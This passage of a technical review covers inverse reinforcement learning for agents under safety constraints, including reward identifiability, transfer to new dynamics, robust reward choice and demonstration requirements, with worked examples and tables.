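If the transition law stays the same and there is only one limit, every consistent reward transfers to a tighter threshold, as the 60% row of the table illustrates. Let r be the reward an observer infers by ignoring the limit. Up to potential shaping, every consistent reward is r + ξΨ for some ξ ≥ 0. Suppose an agent with reward r needs a multiplier of ξ′ to meet the tighter threshold. For an agent with reward r + ξΨ, a multiplier of ξ + ξ′ gives the same penalised reward, r − ξ′Ψ, and therefore the same policy.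 This policy meets the tighter threshold exactly, so it is optimal for both agents.

When an agent faces several limits, tightening one can make another slack. Suppose an agent chooses among a safe action and two risky ones, A and B. One limit caps A at 40% and another caps A and B together at 80%. The agent takes A and B 40% of the time each, so both limits are active. If the first limit falls to 20%, an agent that was only just at its limits takes B 53% of the time. Its total is then 73%, so the second limit becomes slack. An agent with a stronger liking for risk takes B 60% of the time and stays at 80%. Both agents behaved the same way before the change, so we can't predict from that behaviour which of these will happen.

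If only the thresholds change, in whatever direction, it is enough to know the reward up to potential shaping.

Theorem 4.12 also assumes that the reward r(s,a) of each state-action pair stays the same when the transition law changes. If the reward depends on the next state, r(s,a) is an average that changes with the law, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that their proof would need modification. In the earlier example, the action succeeded half the time, so rewards of 4 for success and 0 for failure had the same average, 2, as rewards of −6 for success and 10 for failure. If the success rate rises to 90%, the averages become 3.6 and −4.4, so the action becomes more attractive under the first reward and undesirable under the second.

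In their 2024 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace exact agreement with a tolerance. A reward transfers to a set of transition laws if, for every law in the set, the policy it leads to falls at most ε short of the best possible objective under the true reward. Villin and colleagues also measure transfer by this worst-case shortfall. With this tolerance, the 2024 paper proves that a reward inferred from a single expert can transfer to sufficiently similar laws when the agent has no safety constraints. The error bound grows with the largest angle between the shaping terms of the old law and those of the new one. This angle is small when the laws are close, but the guarantee weakens as γ approaches one. In the example where going earns nothing and B earns 1, the original and the shaped reward both make the agent go as long as at least 74% of attempts succeed.

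Larger changes can reverse the prediction. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, the agent receives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, but its actions don't affect which state comes next. With entropy regularisation, it therefore chooses its actions at random, and it would do the same if the reward in state 1 were −1. Now suppose the dynamics change so that the agent can either stay in state 1 or move to state 0, from which it always returns. At γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the agent chooses to stay in state 1 with probability 66% if the reward there is 1, and 36% if it is −1.

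### The case for ignoring constraints

If the setting will not change, an observer can reasonably ignore the constraints. Under the conditions of Proposition 3.4, the penalised reward r − Ψξ* reproduces the constrained agent's behaviour, and standard methods for inferring rewards can find it without knowing the costs or thresholds. It is also in the set of consistent rewards, where it corresponds to setting all multipliers to zero. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that much of the literature ignores ambiguity because the goal is only to imitate the expert, and any reward in the set may serve that purpose.

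This works only if the reward class contains the penalty. Suppose three actions bring profits of 0, 1 and 2, the agent's reward equals the profit, the entropy weight is 1 and a rule caps the third action at 30%. The agent then takes the actions 19%, 51% and 30% of the time. An observer who ignores the cap and assumes that the reward is some multiple w of the profit cannot reproduce these shares, because any positive w makes the third action the most frequent. The maximum-likelihood fit is w = 0.17, which implies that the agent takes the third action 39% of the time. The inferred reward therefore leads to behaviour that breaks the rule, even in the setting where the observer collected the data.

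A change in the transition law can have the same effect, because the right penalty depends on that law. Suppose the unregularised agent in the two-state example earns 1 for each attempt to go and may spend at most 30% of its time in B. An observer who ignores the cap may infer a reward of 1 for going and −1.11 for each step in B, which makes the agent indifferent between going and not going. If a quarter of the attempts then start to fail, this reward favours always going, which puts the agent in B for 40% of its time, while the real agent still keeps to 30%.

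The penalised reward also misleads when someone removes the constraint. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, warns that an inferred preference for staying at home may instead reflect childcare or a lack of accessible transport. A planner who treats it as a real preference would expect a new bus line to make little difference to these people. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's gridworld experiments, rewards inferred without accounting for the constraints also did much worse once the constraints were removed. Ignoring constraints is therefore safest when the goal is to imitate the agent in an unchanged setting. Observers who don't know the constraints may have to use penalties anyway, but they should not treat the result as the agent's own reward.

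### Choosing well when the set stays wide

An observer who must act in a new setting before narrowing the consistent set has to choose something. Most methods pick an arbitrary reward from the set and then optimise for it. Lazzati and Metelli object that nothing justifies this choice, since the true reward may be quite different, and that these methods give no estimate of how much the choice could cost. They propose to choose the option x that solves

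minimise over x the maximum over all consistent r of L(r, x),

where L(r, x) is the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. Depending on the purpose, x can be a policy for a new transition law, a policy under new constraints, a prediction or a reward.

Their rule can be applied to the one-state example once the cap is removed. Let a policy's loss be the amount by which its regularised objective falls below the best possible value, and suppose the observer is confident that the reward difference is at most 5.

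| Reward difference used | Share of risky actions | Loss if the true difference is 1.10 | Loss if it is 2 | Loss if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 (cap ignored) | 75% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| 5 (arbitrary) | 99% | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2.56 (robust) | 93% | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

For any policy, the loss is largest at one end of the range of possible differences, and the robust policy makes the losses at the two ends equal. Ignoring the cap means assuming that the agent's preference is as weak as the data allow, so it has the largest worst-case loss of the three.

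The result depends on the upper limit of 5, which the observer assumed rather than inferred from the behaviour. As that limit rises, the robust policy approaches always taking the risky action, and its worst-case loss approaches 0.29. A Bayesian observer would instead minimise the average loss, which gives less weight to implausibly strong preferences but requires a probability distribution over rewards. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume only that the true reward is in the set.

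The paper's approach is less strict than requiring all consistent rewards to lead to the same choice, a requirement it attributes to Skalse and colleagues. Its example has three actions and two candidate rewards. The first candidate gives 1 to action 1 and nothing to the others. The second gives 1 − Δ to action 1, 1 to action 2 and nothing to action 3. The candidates disagree about the best action, but for small Δ, action 1 is nearly optimal under both. The paper also says that mixing actions 1 and 2 equally would be better still. This is a mistake, because the mixture loses 0.5 if the first candidate is true. The robust policy takes action 1 with probability 1/(1 + Δ). At Δ = 0.1, that probability is 91% and the loss is at most about 0.09.

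When the task is to output a reward, the robust choice is a centre of the set of rewards consistent with the observed policy, meaning a reward that minimises the greatest distance to any member of the set. This centre may lie outside the set. For example, if only two rewards are consistent, it can lie halfway between them, and the observed policy may not be optimal for it.

Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much more an agent values one policy than another. It finds the smallest and largest values of this difference across all rewards consistent with the data and returns the midpoint, so the error is at most half the range. The published algorithm uses comparisons and demonstrations from agents without safety limits, but the same rule works with the set of rewards consistent with a constrained agent's behavior. In the two-state example with the 30% cap, suppose all three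 rewards lie between 0 and 1. The advantage of going to B and back over waiting for two steps is between 0 and 1.9, so the rule gives 0.95. If the reward is 1 in B and 0 elsewhere, the true advantage is 0.9. An observer who ignores the cap would estimate it as zero.

A robust estimate can still be poor. In the paper's test, a simulated person values three kinds of object on a road, and the algorithm has to estimate how much she prefers steering right to steering left. Six pieces of feedback leave a range from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returns 0.20, which could be off by up to 0.82; the true value is 0.39. An arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could be off by up to 1.64. But because the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't establish which direction she prefers. In such cases, Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more feedback, or accepting a weaker guarantee if no more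 is available.

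## Narrowing the set with assumptions and further observations

Lazzati and Metelli's robust rule does as well as it can with a wide set of consistent rewards, but it doesn't narrow the set. To narrow it, the observer has to assume something about the reward or watch the expert under other conditions.

### Restricting the reward class

The observer may assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as profit or distance travelled, with unknown weights. Under the same assumptions as Theorem 4.12, Proposition 4.14 in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 paper gives a test of whether restricting the reward to this form is enough to determine it exactly.

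By Theorem 4.5, any two consistent rewards then differ by a shaping term plus a combination of the active limits' costs. If both rewards belong to the class, their difference is also a weighted sum of the features. So if zero is the only weighted sum of features that can be built from shaping terms and safety costs, the two rewards must be equal, and only one reward in the class is consistent.

To check this, let Φ be the matrix whose columns are the features. Let Ξ be the matrix with one column for each state's shaping term and one for each safety cost. The condition is

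rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ,

where the rank is the number of linearly independent columns. The condition is stricter than the one in Theorem 4.12, which lets a constant remain. A constant reward is itself a shaping term, so a class that contains it fails.

In an earlier example, a 75% cap applied to two risky actions together, and an agent with β = 1 took the safe action 25% of the time, the first risky action 50% and the second 25%. Shaping adds the same number to all three rewards, and the cap adds ξ to both risky ones. Suppose the observer knows that the actions bring profits of 0, 2 and 1, and assumes that the reward is w times the profit. Shaping and the cap change the rewards of the two risky actions equally, but any change in w changes them by different amounts, so this class of rewards passes, with ranks 3 = 1 + 2. The agent takes the first risky action twice as often as the second,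 so the first action's reward is log 2 higher. This gives w = 0.69 and rewards of 0, 1.39 and 0.69. The observer can then predict that without the cap the agent would take the three actions 14%, 57% and 29% of the time.

Now suppose the observer adds a second feature, equal to 1 for both risky actions and 0 for the safe one, to allow for the agent's own attitude to risk. The combined rank would have to rise to 4 but stays at 3, so the class fails. The weight on profit is still 0.69, but the weight on risk can be any number from −0.69 upwards. This happens because the new feature is the safety cost itself, and adding a positive multiple of an active limit's cost to a consistent reward always gives another consistent reward. This is a problem if the observer added the feature to find out whether the agent minds the risks that the rule restricts.

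A class can also fail when no single feature equals the cost, because a combination of features might. For example, if each of the two risky actions has its own feature, the sum of the two features is the cost. A problem with n states and m actions has nm rewards, so a class can pass only if its rank is at most nm − rank Ξ. With 10 states, 4 actions and two independent limits, this allows at most 28 features. In the two-state example with a cap on time in B, shaping and the cost together can produce every combination of the three rewards, so no class passes.

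The test is not useful for an agent without regularisation. Doubling all of such an agent's rewards does not change its behaviour, so no class of weighted sums can identify a single reward.

### Classes that fail the test but still work

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, partly because Ξ includes the costs of slack limits. In the one-state example with a cap of 95%, assuming that the safe action's reward is zero leaves only one feature, the risky action's reward. This feature coincides with the cost, so the class fails the condition. But an agent with a reward difference of 2 would take the risky action 88% of the time even without the cap, so the limit is slack and the agent's behaviour determines the difference exactly.

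The test also does not account for knowledge that is not linear. For example, suppose the observer knows that the risky action is worth either 1 or 2 more than the safe one. If the agent takes the risky action 75% of the time under the 75% cap, the difference must be 2, because this behaviour requires a difference of at least 1.10.

Suppose only one limit is active, Ξ leaves out the slack limits, and the class contains every weighted sum of its features. If the class fails, it must contain more than one consistent reward. Failure means that some nonzero weighted sum v equals a shaping term plus a multiple of the active cost. The observer can choose the sign of v so that this multiple is not negative, and adding v to the true reward then gives a second such reward.

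Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tried both kinds of class in a gridworld with 36 cells, where a move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The reward was 0.5 in two cells and zero elsewhere, and two constraints each limited the agent's time in a rectangular area to 2%. One class had a feature for each of the 20 boundary cells and passed the test. The other had a feature for every cell and failed, because it contained the constant reward and both safety costs. The algorithm had access to the expert's exact occupancy measure. The table shows how much true reward the agent loses by following the inferred reward.

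| Features | Inference accounts for the limits | Loss with the limits | Loss after removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 boundary cells | Yes | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |
| All 36 cells | Yes | Below 0.000001 | 0.0017 |
| 20 boundary cells | No | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| All 36 cells | No | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The small loss of 0.0017 in the second row depends on which consistent reward the algorithm happened to return. The larger class also contains rewards with large multiples of the safety costs added, which fit the observed behaviour equally well but would lead the agent into the restricted areas once the limits were removed.

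A class that passes gives a single answer even if the assumption behind it is wrong. In the example with profits of 0, 2 and 1, suppose the true rewards are actually 0, 3 and 2.31. The agent behaves exactly as before under the cap, so the observer still infers 0, 1.39 and 0.69 and cannot detect the mistake from the behaviour. Without the cap, the agent would take the safe action 3% of the time, rather than the 14% implied by the inferred rewards.

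A common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. For an entropy-regularised agent without safety constraints, this can determine the reward up to a constant. It does so exactly when constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value never depends on the action, a condition that *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) attributes to Cao and colleagues. With safety constraints, the assumption often doesn't help, because many safety costs mark dangerous states and so also depend only on the state.

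### Assuming few changes or few features

An observer who doesn't know the features may still expect the reward to be simple. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* develops two versions of this idea for tasks with a fixed number of steps, a reward that may change over time, and no safety constraints.

The first version looks for a reward that changes as rarely as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, finds the longest stretch of behaviour that a single unchanging reward can explain, and then starts a new stretch from there. The paper proves that this gives the fewest possible changes and runs in polynomial time. In a gridworld with 25 cells, 50 steps and five changes of reward, the algorithm found all five changes from the exact policy. It needed 8 million trajectories to find all five from demonstrations, and with 200,000 it found only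 1.1 on average.

The second version looks for the smallest number of features that can express the rewards of all time steps. If each time step's reward is a column of a matrix, this number is the matrix's rank. Minimising a rank is hard, so the method minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard convex substitute. The paper tested the inferred rewards in a gridworld with new barriers by computing the log-likelihood of the true agent's trajectories under the resulting policy. The log-likelihood was −1.252, against −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 and −1.355 for two earlier methods.

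Neither version was designed for constrained agents. The first cannot remove the ambiguity that a limit on total cost creates, because adding ξΨ to the reward at every step does not affect the number of changes. The second may help, because adding the cost usually requires one more feature.

### Observing the expert under other thresholds

In the one-state example, the observer can learn more about what the agent prefers by watching it under a looser cap. The true difference between the risky and the safe action's rewards is 2, and β = 1.

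| Cap | Share of risky actions | Inferred reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | At least 0.41 |
| 75% | 75% | At least 1.10 |
| 85% | 85% | At least 1.73 |
| 95% | 88% | Exactly 2 |

The 95% cap does not bind, so the baseline formula applies and gives the exact difference. The observer can leave a cap in place as long as it is loose enough that the agent stops before reaching it.

With a single limit and an unchanged transition law, observing the agent under the loosest threshold makes all the other observations redundant. Up to potential shaping, the rewards consistent with behavior under threshold b are r + cΨ, where r is the true reward and c is at least −ξ(b), the negative of the true agent's multiplier. The multiplier falls or stays the same as the threshold rises, because it is the slope of the concave function V. The set for a looser threshold therefore lies inside the set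 for a tighter one. In the table, the 60% row adds nothing to the 75% row except a check on the model, since an agent that stayed below 60% under the tighter cap would contradict it.

The drawback is that measuring a strong preference exactly requires the observer to let the agent act on it in full, which is the behaviour the limit exists to prevent. This may be acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

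When there are several limits, tightening one can also be informative, and it adds no risk. In the earlier example with risky actions A and B, one limit caps A at 40% and another caps the two together at 80%. The agent takes each of them 40% of the time, which shows that B is worth at least log 2, or 0.69, more than the safe action. Suppose the observer lowers the cap on A to 20%. If the agent then takes B less than 60% of the time, the joint limit is slack, and the log of the ratio of B's probability to the safe action's gives the exact difference in their rewards. If it takes B 60% of the time, the joint limit is still active, but the lower bound rises from 0.69 to log 3, or 1.10.

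Loosening the threshold reveals less about an agent without regularisation. If the cap on time in B rises from 30% to 40% in the two-state example, an agent that prefers to travel will spend 40% of its time there, while one that stays at 30% must be indifferent. The observer can tell the two apart but still learns nothing about how strong the preference is.

### Observing experts under other transition laws

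Changing the thresholds leaves potential shaping untouched, because shaping depends only on the transition law and the discount factor. To remove it, the observer has to see the same reward at work under different dynamics. Suppose two entropy-regularised experts without safety limits share a reward but act under transition laws P¹ and P², with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. The baseline formula applies to both, so

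β log π¹(a|s) + v¹(s) − γ₁ E¹[v¹(s′)] = β log π²(a|s) + v²(s) − γ₂ E²[v²(s′)]

for every state and action. The policies are known and the value functions v¹ and v² are not, which gives nm linear equations in 2n unknowns.

Adding a constant to the reward changes both value functions but neither policy, so the reward can be determined at best up to a constant. Cao and colleagues proved that this is achieved if the two problems are "value-distinguishing", meaning that v¹ − γ₁E¹[v¹] and v² − γ₂E²[v²] can agree everywhere only if v¹ or v² is constant. Rolland and colleagues turned this into a condition that is easier to check. They stacked the coefficients of the equations into a matrix with 2n columns and proved that the reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1.

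The two-state example shows how a second law removes the shaping. Suppose that going from A to B always succeeds in one setting and succeeds half the time in another. Let a change in the reward be potential shaping in both, with function η in the first and ζ in the second. Waiting requires 0.1η(A) = 0.1ζ(A), so the functions agree at A, and returning then requires them to agree at B. Going requires

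η(A) − 0.9 η(B) = η(A) − 0.45 η(A) − 0.45 η(B),

which holds only if η(A) = η(B). The change in the reward is therefore a constant.

Two experts under the same transition law can also be enough to identify the reward if one discounts future rewards less than the other. Rolland and colleagues show that the condition for this is the same as for identifying a state-only reward from one expert.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if part of the state, like the weather, evolves on its own, whatever the agent does. A bonus for sunny days changes no decision under any such dynamics, so behaviour cannot reveal it. An observer who only wants to predict behaviour doesn't need to know about the bonus, as long as the weather remains outside the agent's control.

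### When the same limit is active in every setting

The two-expert results assume that the agents have no safety limits, but we can use Theorem 4.5 to derive what happens when they do. Suppose a limit with cost Ψ is active in several settings and r is consistent with the behaviour in all of them. In each setting, r is then the sum of a subgradient, a shaping term, a term for unused actions and the costs of the active limits, including ξΨ for some ξ ≥ 0. Adding cΨ to r, with c > 0, only changes ξ to ξ + c, which the theorem also allows. So r + cΨ is also consistent with the behaviour in all of these settings, however many there are and however much their dynamics differ.

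New dynamics alone therefore can't show how strongly the agent wants what the limit restricts. They can help if they make the limit slack. Suppose an entropy-regularised agent with β = 1 earns 4 for each step in B and nothing elsewhere, and may spend at most 30% of its time there. If every attempt to go succeeds, the cap is active, and the observer gets only a lower bound on the value of a trip. If half the attempts fail, the agent tries to go 76% of the time and spends about a quarter of its time in B. The cap is now slack, so the behaviour gives an equation. With x, y and z as the rewards for waiting, going and returning,

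y + 0.45z − 1.45x = 1.80.

If only a quarter of the attempts succeed, the cap is again slack, and the behaviour gives

y + 0.225z − 1.225x = 0.90.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives z − x = 4, and then y = x. The observer has found the reward up to a constant without loosening the cap.

This works for success rates up to about 60%, above which the agent reaches the cap. At a success rate of zero, the agent never gets to B, so the observer learns nothing about the reward there. The observer therefore needs settings where the agent can reach what the limit restricts, but not so easily that the limit binds. A setting that limits a different cost could also work.

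Observers can combine several settings with a restricted reward class. By the reasoning in Proposition 4.14, the difference between two consistent rewards must be a weighted sum of the features, and in every setting it must also equal a shaping term plus a combination of active costs. A class that fails the test in each setting separately may therefore still determine the reward when the observer uses all the settings together.

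### Why passing a rank test is not enough

Almost any two transition laws pass the two-expert test. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) proved that the pairs that pass are dense, meaning an arbitrarily small change can turn a failing pair into a passing one. But such a change also has an arbitrarily small effect on behaviour, so an observer with imperfect knowledge of the policies may be unable to detect it.

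Example 3.3 in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper shows how badly this can fail. An agent with γ = 0.9 and β = 1 earns a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Under the first transition law, the next state is 0 with probability 75%, whatever the agent does. Under the second, it is 0 with probability 25%, except that one of the two actions in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount δ. The pair of laws passes the rank test for every δ above zero.

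The opposite reward, −1 in state 1, leads to exactly the same behaviour as the true reward under the first law, because the actions make no difference. Under the second law, the behaviour is nearly the same. At δ = 0.01, an agent in state 0 takes the action that avoids the extra risk of staying there 50.2% of the time with the true reward and 49.8% with the opposite one. The observer would need to see this choice about 50,000 times for the gap to reach two standard errors.

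Suppose the observer settles on the opposite reward and uses it under a new law, where the agent in state 0 can either stay or move to state 1 for good. With the true reward, the agent moves 79% of the time at each step. With the inferred one, it moves 4% of the time, and its discounted total, including entropy, falls 4.81 short of a best possible value of about 16.2. (As printed, the paper's formula for the new law puts the choice in state 1 instead, which would give a loss of only 1.14 and so appears to be a misprint.)

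Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with principal angles, which measure the difference in direction between two sets of shaping terms. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a nonzero vector in one set and a nonzero vector in the other. The second is the smallest such angle among vectors perpendicular to those two, and so on. The first angle is always zero because both sets contain the constant rewards. The second is above zero exactly when the pair of sets passes the rank test, but it can be tiny. In the counterexample, it shrinks in proportion to δ.

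Theorem 3.10 turns the second angle θ into a guarantee for two experts. If the inferred reward makes both experts' policies optimal to within ε̂, then under any transition law it leads to a policy that is optimal for the true reward to within

ε = ε̂ / [ κσ sin²(θ/2) ].

The constants κ and σ depend on the regulariser and the decision problem. The angle matters because the inferred reward has to fit both experts approximately. The rewards that fit one expert exactly can be pictured as a flat surface through the true reward, and those that fit approximately as a thin slab around that surface. The inferred reward lies where the two experts' slabs overlap. This overlap stays close to the true reward, up to a constant, when the slabs cross at a wide angle, but extends a long way when they are almost parallel.

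In the two-state example, the shaping terms form a plane in the three-dimensional space of rewards, so θ is the angle between two planes. The table compares three possible second settings with a first setting in which every attempt to go succeeds.

| Success rate in the second setting | Second principal angle | 1 / sin²(θ/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.17° | About 480,000 |
| 50% | 10.6° | 117 |
| 10% | 24.0° | 23 |

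All three pairs pass the rank test, but at 99% the guarantee is over 4,000 times weaker than at 50%.

The constants can make the guarantee weak even at a wide angle. For entropy regularisation, they grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). With two actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and an entropy weight of 1, the exponential factors alone multiply the error by about 2 trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and note that the bound covers the worst case. A different regulariser, Tsallis-1/2 entropy, avoids the exponential growth.

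In practice, wider angles improved transfer. The paper tested two experts in a gridworld, one with wind from the north and the other with wind from the east, and recovered a reward from between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations per expert. Stronger wind made the experts' transition laws more different and widened the second angle. The recovered reward worked better as a result, under a south wind and in a windless grid where the actions had swapped directions.

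Theorem 3.11 gives the corresponding bound for transfer from a single expert to a similar law:

ε = (2/κ) max{ 2ε̂/σ, D² sin²θₘₐₓ },

where θₘₐₓ is the largest principal angle between the two laws and D is the greatest distance between two rewards in the class.

Both theorems apply to agents without safety limits. If the same limit is active in two settings, the observer has to add its cost to both sets of shaping terms. The enlarged sets then share the cost as well as the constant rewards, so the second angle is zero unless the cost is constant. When that angle is zero, the bound in Theorem 3.10 becomes infinite, which agrees with the derivation from Theorem 4.5 above.

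### Choosing which environments to observe

Demonstrations are often hard to collect, so it matters which environments the observer uses. Villin and colleagues developed a method for choosing these environments one at a time from a finite list. It applies to entropy-regularised experts without safety limits, whose reward is a weighted sum of known features.

The method first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then always picks the environment with the largest information gain. The gain is large when the expert's behaviour in an environment depends noticeably on aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations revealed little about.

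Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the worst loss across the listed environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. For environments outside the list, an additional error can remain however many demonstrations there are, because some aspects of the reward may affect behaviour there but in none of the listed environments.

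In one experiment, the learner received 100 demonstrations in total from 10 randomly generated environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. The table shows the worst loss across 1,000 new environments, averaged over 20 runs. In the first set of training environments, every pair of environments differed by a similar amount. In the second, some environments were near duplicates and others were unlike the rest.

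| Choice of environment | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gain from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Cycling first, then largest gain | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Earlier environment-design method | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Cycling throughout | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One fixed environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |

When the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, using several of them mattered far more than choosing carefully among them. Careful choice helped when some were near duplicates, because cycling through all the environments wastes demonstrations on those that add little.

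The advantage was larger in a second experiment with 100 random mazes. A variant that picks the largest gain from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling did with 100. The full method caught up with this variant after about 60 demonstrations. The theoretical guarantees do not cover the variant, because it skips the first phase.

For a constrained agent, the same measure of information would be zero in the direction of an active limit's cost function, because increasing the agent's reward for what the limit restricts doesn't change its behaviour. A learner using this measure would have to look for environments where the limit is slack.

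The learner in the maze experiment often chose mazes where the expert could not reach any goal. When such a maze was otherwise open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the cells it could reach.

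## Estimating the reward from a finite set of demonstrations

Most of the results so far assume that the observer knows the expert's policy exactly. In practice, the observer has to estimate it from a finite number of recorded runs. At an active safety limit, a tiny sampling error in the estimated policy can move the inferred reward from one end of the consistent set to the other.

### Estimating the occupancy measure

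Suppose the observer has N demonstrations, each recording the expert's states and actions from step 0 to step T. In their 2023 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour estimate the occupancy measure by adding up the discounted visits to each state-action pair and averaging over the runs:

μ̂(s,a) = ((1 − γ)/N) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ 1{run i takes action a in state s at step t},

where 1{·} equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

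In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, suppose a single run consists of waiting, going, returning, going and returning. The five steps have weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081, 0.073 and 0.066, so the estimate is 0.1 for waiting, 0.163 for going and 0.147 for returning. These add up to only 0.41 because the other 59% of the weight belongs to steps after the recording stops. With 43 steps, only about 1% would be missing. Longer recordings reduce this truncation error, but reducing the random error requires more runs.

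The estimate is usually not the occupancy measure of any policy. Noise and truncation make it violate the flow equations, and it may exceed a threshold that the expert respects. An observer who knows the transition law can satisfy the flow equations by estimating the expert's policy from how often it takes each action in each state, then computing that policy's occupancy measure, but this estimate may still exceed the threshold. If it does, the exact tests for consistency no longer apply, because no reward can make a policy optimal if it violates the constraints.

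### The min-max problem

A more tolerant method looks for the reward under which the expert falls least short of the best permitted policy. For a reward r and the expert's true occupancy measure μᴱ, the shortfall is

max over μ in F of [r·μ − f(μ)] − [r·μᴱ − f(μᴱ)].

It is never negative, because μᴱ is itself in F, and it is zero exactly when the expert is optimal for r. The term f(μᴱ) does not depend on r, so leaving it out does not change which rewards minimise the shortfall. This gives the problem

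minimise over r in the reward class the maximum over μ in F of r·(μ − μᴱ) − f(μ).

The solutions are exactly the consistent rewards in the class, provided there is at least one (Proposition 4.2 in the 2023 paper). A consistent reward has a shortfall of zero, the lowest possible, so every solution must also have a shortfall of zero and is therefore consistent. If the class contains no consistent reward, the solution is the reward for which the expert is least suboptimal.

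The problem is convex in r because the inner maximum is taken over functions that are linear in r. If f is strictly convex, optimising any solution also recovers the expert's policy. Without regularisation this can fail, because if the reward class contains the zero reward, that reward is a solution and every permitted policy is optimal for it.

With a finite set of demonstrations, the observer replaces μᴱ with an estimate μ̂ and has to bound the reward class. If μ̂ lies outside F, some reward gives it a higher total than any permitted policy, and scaling up that reward lowers the objective without limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore use weighted sums of features in which the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1.

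The type of bound on the weights also affects how the method treats errors in the data. Exchanging the minimum and the maximum turns the problem into a search for a permitted policy that is close to the demonstrations and has a low penalty f. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the distance from the demonstrations is the largest difference in the average of any single feature. If the observer bounds the sum of squared weights instead, the distance is the Euclidean distance between the two lists of feature averages.

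### The algorithm

The algorithm in the 2023 paper replaces the safety limits with Lagrange multipliers and updates the policy, the reward weights w and the multipliers ξ in a single loop. It starts from any policy that gives every action some probability, with w = 0 and ξ = 0. With Φ as the matrix of features and η as the learning rate, each round has four steps:

1. Compute the penalised reward, r = Φw − Ψξ.
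2. Improve the policy slightly for this reward.
3. Change the weights to w − ηΦᵀ(μ − μ̂), where μ is the occupancy measure of the new policy, and move them back to the nearest permitted weights if they break the bound.
4. Change each multiplier to ξᵢ − η(bᵢ − Cᵢ(μ)), or to zero if this is negative.

The policy step is an entropy-regularised natural policy gradient update. It makes the new probability of action a in state s proportional to

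π(a|s)^(1 − ηβ/(1 − γ)) · exp( ηQ(s,a)/(1 − γ) ),

where Q is the value of the action under the current policy. A small η keeps the new policy close to the old one. At η = (1 − γ)/β the old policy drops out, and the probabilities become proportional to exp(Q/β).

The reward step compares the policy with the demonstrations and lowers the next round's weight on any feature the policy collects more of than the expert did. The multiplier step compares the policy's cost with the threshold and raises the penalty if the cost is above it.

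In the one-state example, the only unknown is the difference Δ between the risky and the safe action's rewards. Suppose the observer knows that the expert takes the risky action exactly 75% of the time under the 75% cap, and that γ = 0.5, β = 1 and η = 0.5. From Δ = 0, the policy starts at 50% and the reward step raises Δ to 0.125, then to 0.23 and 0.33, until it settles at 1.10. The policy never exceeds the cap on the way, so the multiplier stays at zero. Other starting values lead to other results:

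| Starting difference | Final difference | Final multiplier | Share of risky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 0 | 75% |
| 3 | 2.05 | 0.95 | 75% |
| 5 | 3.05 | 1.95 | 75% |

If the policy takes too many risky actions, the reward step lowers the reward and the multiplier step raises the penalty by the same amount. The result therefore depends on the starting point. All three differences are consistent with the behaviour, but the published algorithm starts at zero and would return 1.10, the same answer an observer would get by ignoring the cap. This output is only one member of the set, and an observer who wants the rest can use Theorem 4.5 to find them.

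Earlier work had proved that updates of this kind converge for CMDPs with a known reward and for reward inference without safety limits. The 2023 paper does not prove convergence for reward inference with safety limits. Its code includes a version that updates the occupancy measure directly, which has general convergence guarantees and works with any convex regularisation. The paper's experiments used the policy version because it was easier to tune and converged faster.

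### How many demonstrations are enough

Theorem 5.1 gives a number of demonstrations that keeps the loss from sampling error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d features, that the absolute weights add up to at most 1, and that no feature exceeds R in absolute value. The observer then needs

N = (32R²/ε²) log(2d/δ) and T = log(ε/(8R)) / log γ,

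both rounded up. For 36 features bounded by 1, an error of 0.1, a failure probability of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, N is 3,200 × log 1,440, or about 23,300 trajectories, each of length 42. That is about a million observed decisions.

| Permitted loss ε | Trajectories | Length | Bound on the difference in action probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,272 | 42 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 93,087 | 49 | 0.32 |
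| 0.01 | 2,327,168 | 64 | 0.14 |

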